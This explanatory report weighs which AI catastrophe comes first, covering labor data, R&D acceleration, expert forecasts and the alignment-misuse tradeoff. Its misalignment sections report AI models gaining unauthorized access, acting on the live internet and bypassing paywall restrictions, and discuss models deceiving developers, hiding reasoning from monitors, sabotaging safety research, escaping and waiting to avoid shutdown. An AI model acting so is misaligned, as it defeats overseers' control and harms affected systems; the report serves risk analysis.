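Fast AI progress makes it more likely that a coup or an AI takeover would come before gradual disempowerment. A laboratory might develop a much more capable model in months, but replacing a country's workforce means rewriting contracts, building robots and changing laws. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year, a coup or takeover could happen while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming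 that AI progress will continue without interruption. A major war or a ban on advanced AI could also stop gradual disempowerment partway.

### How much human work AI has replaced so far

By late 2026, AI had replaced far fewer workers than the argument requires. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best American evidence, from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

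Young workers have done much worse. By June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them work.

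Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the study, argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation. The newer data weaken the case for one alternative explanation, high interest rates, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

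France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's overall effect on jobs, partly because few firms had adopted it extensively.

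The US unemployment rate is even less informative. It fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force also shrank by 1 million over the year. Together, these figures imply that the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Unemployment fell because the labor force shrank, not because more people found work. Carbonaro quotes an economist who attributes the slow growth in the labor supply to aging and immigration.

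These figures are evidence that AI has not yet made people economically unnecessary. Employers in both countries still need nearly all their workers, and governments still depend on the taxes those workers pay. If fewer young people get a first job, there may be fewer experienced workers in ten years, which would give companies another reason to use AI. But nobody can tell from payroll data whether that will happen.

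The figures are a much weaker measure of political influence. Retired people don't work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. Employment can also overstate influence, since a manager who approves whatever an AI recommends still counts as employed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence over the economy while employment stays high.

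Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, its role in courts and lawmaking, and how well ordinary democratic methods still change policy. The most useful figure for the tax loop would be the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. If that share fell sharply and governments became less responsive to voters, this would be much stronger evidence for the theory than a weak job market for graduates.

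## How capable misaligned AI must be to cause a catastrophe

Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe while nearly everyone still has a job. The AI might start inside the company that built it, where it would already be writing code and running experiments. To succeed, it would need a motive to work against people, access to important systems and enough ability to win. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, writes in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (April 2025) that more capable AI is likely to have more of all three.

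### Motive, access and ability

Greenblatt mainly worries about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and works against them. He expects this to become more likely as AI gets better at reasoning that people can't read. Many models work through a problem in written notes, known as a chain of thought, and developers can search these notes for signs of a plot. A model that reasons more internally could plan to deceive its developers without writing any of the plan down. Future designs might replace the notes with an internal code that people can't understand. Greenblatt also expects companies to rely more on training that rewards models for succeeding at long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

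A commenter on the forum version of the post added that people can oversee a weak AI fairly well during training, but that oversight gets harder as AI improves, and that systematic mistakes in it produce misaligned AI. For example, if the people grading a model's proofs can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, training rewards convincing proofs even when they're wrong.

Companies also give more capable AI more work and check less of that work. When Greenblatt wrote, people usually reviewed what AI produced, especially where a mistake would be serious. Once AI works faster and better than its reviewers, checking everything would waste much of its value. He therefore expects companies to let powerful AI run on its own at a massive scale, with access to many of their systems.

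More capable AI is better at gaining power. A misaligned AI could do some damage without leaving its assigned job, for instance by slowly weakening the company's computer security. Escaping, so that copies of the AI run where the company can't control them, would probably take more skill. Taking over the world would take far more, because the AI would have to outcompete humanity. Greenblatt points out that it would still have to do this even if the company were completely reckless and the AI escaped easily.

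A model might use sabotage to contribute to a takeover that it couldn't carry out itself. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that carefully sabotages safety research. If the company relied on that research to test its next model, it might trust a more capable system that was also misaligned. Starting a catastrophe could therefore require less capability than completing it.

### Estimates at three levels of AI

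Greenblatt's post roughly estimates the risk at three levels of AI, which he defines by how much the AI helps with AI research and development (R&D). The descriptions of the first two levels come from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, the post he uses for his definitions.

| Help with AI R&D | What the AI is like | Largely unmitigated risk, expressed as a chance of AI takeover |
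|---|---|---|
| 3x multiplier | A fairly junior engineer, but very fast and knowledgeable | 0.25% |
| 10x multiplier | A typical engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more knowledgeable | About 5% |
| Full automation | Human researchers no longer add substantial value | About 25% |

Greenblatt's 5% figure means that the risks from misaligned AI at the 10x level are about as bad as a 5% chance of AI takeover. His percentages are therefore not quite forecasts of takeover, since they can also include lesser harm. He calls them very uncertain and very sensitive to the details of the systems. They are one researcher's guesses from early 2025, not results from an experiment or formal model.

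Greenblatt uses "basically unmitigated" to mean that the company makes no special effort to deal with serious misalignment that isn't obvious. It still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons, such as retraining a model that keeps ignoring customers' instructions or protecting its computers from thieves. A company that also monitored its AI for sabotage should face a lower risk than the table shows, but he doesn't estimate how much lower.

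The risk of takeover rises steeply from a 3x AI to a 10x AI because motive, access and ability all increase together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3x AI has a 5% chance of being egregiously misaligned, a 25% chance of getting the access it needs if it is misaligned, and a 20% chance of taking over if it gets that access. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance of takeover. If the three figures rise to 20%, 50% and 50% for a 10x AI, the chance of takeover is 5%, which is twenty times higher even though no single figure has grown more than fourfold. If they rise further to 40%, 80% and 80%, it is about 26%.

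The risk therefore has no clear starting point, but it could still rise very quickly. Greenblatt expects the sharpest rise around the time AI can replace a large fraction of human intellectual work. A misaligned AI might make the rise even sharper by waiting. If people would shut down or retrain an AI after a failed attempt, one with a poor chance of success would have a reason to behave well until its chances improved.

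### Plausible before catastrophic

Greenblatt thinks egregious misalignment will probably become plausible substantially before it becomes catastrophic. He calls it plausible once it has more than a 5% chance of arising without anyone deliberately causing it. He compares this with the level at which the overall risk, without focused countermeasures, is more than 3% as bad as AI takeover. He estimates that AI reaches this second level between a 3x and a 10x multiplier.

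Between the two levels, a company could have a model that it shouldn't trust but that can't yet do irreparable damage. This would be the best time to catch an AI plotting against its developers, because people could survive and learn from what they found. The gap between the levels also means that finding a misaligned model isn't by itself evidence that a takeover is close.

Greenblatt thinks tests of whether a model could plausibly be misaligned are less important as a warning, because the warning would come before most of the danger. By the time the risk is huge, he expects AI to be so obviously powerful that it should be much easier to persuade people to take misalignment seriously. The tests could still help a company decide which weaker models it can trust to supervise stronger ones. His conclusion that the warning matters less seems too relaxed if AI improves very quickly, because a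 company might need most of the time between the warning and the danger to build its defenses.

Greenblatt makes an exception for AI that keeps reasoning in notes people can read. Egregious misalignment might then become plausible only once AI was already very capable and had extensive access, leaving little or no gap between the two levels. But he considers the overall risk in that case substantially lower. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, AI probably won't keep reasoning in readable notes, which is the more dangerous case.

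### How much AI speeds up AI research

Using these estimates requires knowing today's multiplier, which nobody has measured directly. The multiplier refers to researchers' labor. A 3x AI is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast as they would with only the AI available to the public in January 2023. The definition assumes that the company spends as much on running its AI assistants as on salaries.

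Research speeds up by less than the multiplier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and may have to wait for it. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, since part of it comes from using more computing power to train models. The *Breakdown* post estimates that a 3x multiplier makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, and a 10x multiplier about 3.2 times as fast.

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October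 2025.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

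METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't judge that figure well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### From faster progress to a multiplier

METR measured how fast models improve, while Greenblatt's estimates depend on how much AI adds to researchers' labor. Converting one into the other requires assumptions, and different reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

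The *Breakdown* post assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and that AI doesn't speed up the rest. To double overall progress, software would then have to improve 3.5 times as fast, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2. If limited computing power wastes a quarter of the additional labor, as the post roughly assumes for a 3x AI, AI would have to multiply labor by about 4.3. Counting only the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI lowers that multiplier to about 3.7.

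Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a much higher figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that the discovery of better algorithms would have to go two to three times as fast. She assumes that labor and computing power matter about equally for these discoveries. With the same computing power, doubling the rate would then take four times as much labor, and tripling it nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labor to keep up the new pace. She therefore suggests that the multiplier may now be about 10x, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

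Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12x, which fits Cotra's figure, but such estimates are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

If the risk rises smoothly between Greenblatt's guesses, the chance of takeover is about 0.5% at 4x, compared with 5% at 10x. Both conversions may be somewhat low, because AI was already helping researchers during the period METR used for comparison.

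### Success rates and thresholds

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's AI agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

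Agents' success rate doesn't measure how much they speed up research. Even if agents instantly did 46% of a researcher's work, the researcher would finish only about 1.9 times as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. The true effect could be smaller, since people have to check the agents' work and redo what they get wrong. It could also be larger, if agents run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

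OpenAI had reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents run. An agent that spends three days on a failed experiment raises it as much as one that spends three days making a discovery.

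According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches its formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress when overall progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, or when the company expects it to be. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather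 than on what we have observed from current models".

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It also concerns overall progress, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic has 2x AI in Greenblatt's sense. If AI had doubled overall progress, Greenblatt's multiplier would be at least 4x by either conversion above.

### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased system called Model 2. It concludes that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, and that either model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades its behavior without Anthropic knowing.

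That second conclusion combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, a review of how Anthropic trained the new models, and direct tests of their behavior. Each alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. But a model that could tell when it was being tested might have behaved well only during the tests, and an earlier model with the same ability might have made Anthropic's past experience look better than it was. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

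Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards. It thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have hidden misalignment of this pervasive kind. Its case for low risk therefore depends heavily on not having built such a model or, in Greenblatt's terms, more on the absence of a motive than on limits to access or ability.

Outside reviewers have partly agreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, without the access to other data that METR had when it studied the pace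 of research.

Anthropic's risk assessments have become slightly less reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that year as very low but not negligible. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for hazards such as AI tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of security incidents involving its own models.

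In three of these incidents, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another organization's test environment gave the models internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

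Anthropic later found milder cases in its tests and everyday work. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

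These incidents are strong evidence that current models are sometimes misaligned. They are weaker evidence of egregious misalignment, since the models seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task rather than carrying out a long-term plan against their developers. But an AI that tries too hard to finish a task could do serious damage if it had much more access. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called on companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

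### How large a lead the other risks have

Misuse most clearly requires the least capable AI, since Anthropic already treats its models as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. If today's multiplier is between 4x and 10x, Greenblatt's guesses imply that the same generation of AI carries a misalignment risk equivalent to a 0.5% to 5% chance of takeover when companies take no special precautions. Large-scale misuse therefore becomes possible well before AI reaches his 25% level, but the risk of takeover is already more than negligible when misuse on that scale becomes possible.

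Power grabs have a smaller and less certain lead over misalignment. They need less capable AI than a takeover by misaligned AI does, but plotters in a major country may need AI close to the level that fully automates AI research. Gradual disempowerment has hardly any lead by the time it becomes catastrophic. For people to lose nearly all their economic influence, AI has to do most kinds of human work, which is probably at least as hard as automating AI research.

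Misuse's lead over misalignment could be short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it by the end of that year. Misuse's lead would then last about one more year from December 2026, until largely unmitigated misalignment carried a one-in-four chance of takeover. Cotra says the simplest extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year.

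These extrapolations may overestimate how fast AI will improve. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the work in at least one important kind of engineering. If messy problems or a shortage of computing power slow AI progress, the lead could last several years. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

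A lead of one to several years gives terrorists and hackers time to act, if they are willing and able to, but it may be too short for people plotting a power grab who must wait for an automated army.

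## What experts and forecasters expect

Most of the probabilities so far come from individual researchers, such as Greenblatt's for misalignment and Davidson's for coups. Surveys and forecasting tournaments pool many more people's judgments. They are less useful for predicting which catastrophe comes first than their exact percentages make them seem, because their definitions of catastrophe differ widely and they rarely include separate questions about each kind.

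*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a world that takes no new precautions against AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a world where governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

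| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Shown only in a chart | 9% | 125 |

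The misalignment figure of 17% follows from the study's finding that mitigations would lower the risk by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

### Why the ranking is not an order

These figures are too close to support a ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks are 3 points above power centralization. If the two groups of experts were independent samples, the 95% range for that gap would run from power centralization being about 6 points higher to weapons and cyberattacks being about 12 points higher. The intervals also measure only how much the average might change with different experts, not whether the experts are right.

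The top category, "dangerous capabilities", covers AI that is good at deception, weapons design, hacking or copying itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. People who expect misuse first and people who expect an AI takeover first could therefore both give it a high score. The power centralization category is also much broader than coups, since it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

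The experts did not say when in the five years a catastrophe would happen. If the figures for weapons (21%) and misalignment (17%) are correct, and the two dangers are independent and each has a constant hazard rate, weapons would come first in about 56% of the cases where at least one of the two catastrophes happens by 2030. In about 66% of all cases, neither would have happened by then, and the survey does not cover which would come first afterward.

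Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so a somewhat different group produced each figure. People who specialize in a risk may also worry about it more than others do. One question avoids this problem because all the experts could choose from all 24 risks. It asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the five years, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices. This is the study's best evidence that experts worry more in the near term about what people will do with AI than about AI's own goals, although they may not expect the risks that concern them most to happen first.

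The estimates that assume ordinary precautions are even closer together, from 9% to 12%. Each of the four risks falls by roughly two-fifths to a half, so the experts apparently did not think the precautions would work much better against one than another. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, and different experts may have imagined different policies.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

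The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the survey's questions, experts had to rate each outcome by its worst type of harm, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

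The severity scale matters most for comparing weapons with power grabs. An authoritarian takeover of a country is only "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless it locks the regime in, spreads across the world or does enough other damage. The catastrophic level therefore excludes some successful coups but includes expensive cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the types of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

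The results for other risks also suggest that many experts were not thinking of mass death. With mitigations, they gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Data centers and layoffs could plausibly do $100 billion of damage in five years, but it is much harder to see how they would kill a million people.

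### Forecasts that require hundreds of millions of deaths

Forecasting tournaments have used a much stricter definition of AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), an AI catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade each other.

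The median AI expert in the tournament gave this a 0.35% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.01%. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the experts' figure and 2,000 times the superforecasters'. The definition probably explains much of the difference, but the choice of average also matters, because Saeri and colleagues report means and the tournament reports medians. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, where a few very high answers can raise the mean.

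The superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk partly because they expected slow AI progress. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they did not expect advanced AI to have a 50% chance of existing until 2060. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among the experts. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose to at least 1.5%. Different timelines could therefore explain a good part of their disagreement with the experts.

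The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a standing panel, known as LEAP, of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as 339 people from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of the same kind of catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

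| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 when neither assumption is made. With rapid progress, the forecast chance is about twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is partly because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

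### Forecasts of separate dangers

None of these forecasts gives separate dates for misuse, power grabs and AI takeover. A single probability that AI will destroy humanity, often called P(doom), doesn't distinguish between them either. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up one number for a question with so many parts. But a few of the institute's questions come closer to ranking these risks.

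LEAP asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military AI was the next most common answer, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The first AI disaster to kill 50 people may therefore be an accident that fits none of the four catastrophes, and it would be little evidence of which of them would come first.

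These answers also make the Delphi figures look high. The median expert thought that if a disaster of this size happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although their financial threshold was the same and their death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap may be because Saeri and colleagues used means and counted political harms. They may also have added up losses over several years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event.

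The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even with slow progress, cumulative losses from 2026 onward would pass $100 billion by 2029.

The forecasting question closest to power grabs is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040 but, if AI progress is rapid, gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them. Those eight include the United States, Japan and Germany. The estimate covers every route to authoritarian rule, including the slow removal of checks on government power that Hungary and Venezuela went through without AI,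 and the new regimes need not be permanent.

Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, according to a comment on the XPT summary. Their estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover, so it leaves out the cases where something else happens earlier, which matter for deciding what comes first. It is far above the superforecasters' 2.13% for any AI catastrophe by 2100, but that figure covers only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which a takeover need not do.

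The dangers may be hard to forecast separately because they overlap. Some LEAP forecasters found it hard to imagine any future catastrophe in which AI played no part. For example, a war in which both sides used AI to choose targets could count as an AI catastrophe or simply as a war.

AI models can answer many more questions than a panel of experts has time for. In September 2026, the institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which several leading models update their forecasts every week. It has separate forecasts for biological and cyber risks, but its published summary doesn't mention any for power grabs or AI takeover. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how far that skill carries over to less ordinary ones.

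### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked the track record of the kinds of forecasters behind these numbers by comparing forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

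Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

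These failures are related, because test scores, mathematics and company revenue all depend on how fast AI improves. Forecasters who misjudged that speed would get most of the questions wrong. The most useful correction is to give LEAP's figures for rapid progress more weight than its forecasters did. This would raise the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.3% toward 1%, still far below the Delphi study's 21%.

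Forecasters' record on AI capabilities doesn't show how well they can predict catastrophes. Most correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI improved much faster than they expected. They could underestimate what AI can do and still be right, or even too pessimistic, about how much damage it will cause. A catastrophe also depends on what attackers, soldiers and governments do, and none of the forecasts Todd scored tested anyone's ability to predict that.

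Waiting won't quickly show which forecasters are right either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and an observer trusts them equally. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the observer should be only about 55% confident that the first forecaster was the better one.

In the Forecasting Research Institute project behind *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe spent eight weeks with people who feared it would. They looked for events, most of which would happen by 2030 if at all, that would change each side's estimate the most. A similar exercise between people who expect misuse first and people who expect a takeover first would do more to settle the order than another survey of their current opinions.

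## How one catastrophe changes the odds of the others

According to the estimate, weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe before misalignment does in about 56% of cases, assuming the two dangers are independent. They probably aren't, because work that makes one AI catastrophe less likely can make another more likely, and the first catastrophe could prevent a later one or bring it closer.

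### Why obedient AI helps people who want power

Anyone who wants to rule a country with AI needs AI that follows orders, because setting up a dictatorship takes a long series of steps, and nobody could complete them with AI that kept working toward something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the resulting problem the AGI alignment dilemma: misaligned AGI may take over, while aligned AGI may help its operators to do so.

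The philosopher Simon Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, had already argued that intent-aligned AGI would give its operators so much power that someone would almost certainly exploit it catastrophically eventually. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree about the danger but deny that it follows from the definition of alignment, because it threatens people whose wishes the AI ignores, and an AGI could be aligned with everyone. In practice, though, people who get access to a model can often change whom it serves by using the same techniques that aligned it.

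They therefore describe a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, people use AI to take over in 20% of cases. If it fails, AI takes over in 40% of cases and people take over in only 5%, because their AI is unreliable. The overall chance is 20% for AI takeover and 12.5% for human takeover. If better research raises the chance of success to 80%, AI takeover falls to 8% and human takeover rises to 17%, which makes human takeover more likely than AI takeover. The total risk still drops from 32.5% to 25%, so the research was worth doing if the two outcomes are equally bad.

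People who disagree about how hard alignment is should therefore expect different catastrophes. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that if we learn that misaligned AGI is unlikely to take over, we may have reason to worry more about misuse.

### Which techniques make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about techniques that give people finer control over what AI does. One family of these techniques trains a model on ratings of its answers by people or another AI. This makes the model more helpful and honest, so it can also give better answers to dangerous questions. Developers train it to refuse those questions, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anthropic researchers introduced one such technique, constitutional AI, and acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

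In representation engineering, researchers identify the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it to make the model more honest. The same method could make the model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model only its developers can use it, unless someone steals the weights.

A third example is corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI after building it, including by changing its goals. Safety researchers want this in case training goes wrong. But whoever controls a corrigible AI can also give it a catastrophic goal. AGI that firmly resisted misuse would reduce this risk, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. However, it might also resist developers who tried to correct its goals after discovering they were wrong.

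The tradeoff is probably weaker than these examples suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare aligned AI with AI that nobody has trained to be useful, which no company would sell. Companies would teach their models to follow instructions even if they didn't fear AI takeover, because customers pay for it. Alignment research adds to the danger only if it makes AI more obedient than commercial training would have. That extra obedience could still matter in a coup, because the plotters need their AI to follow orders at the critical moment.

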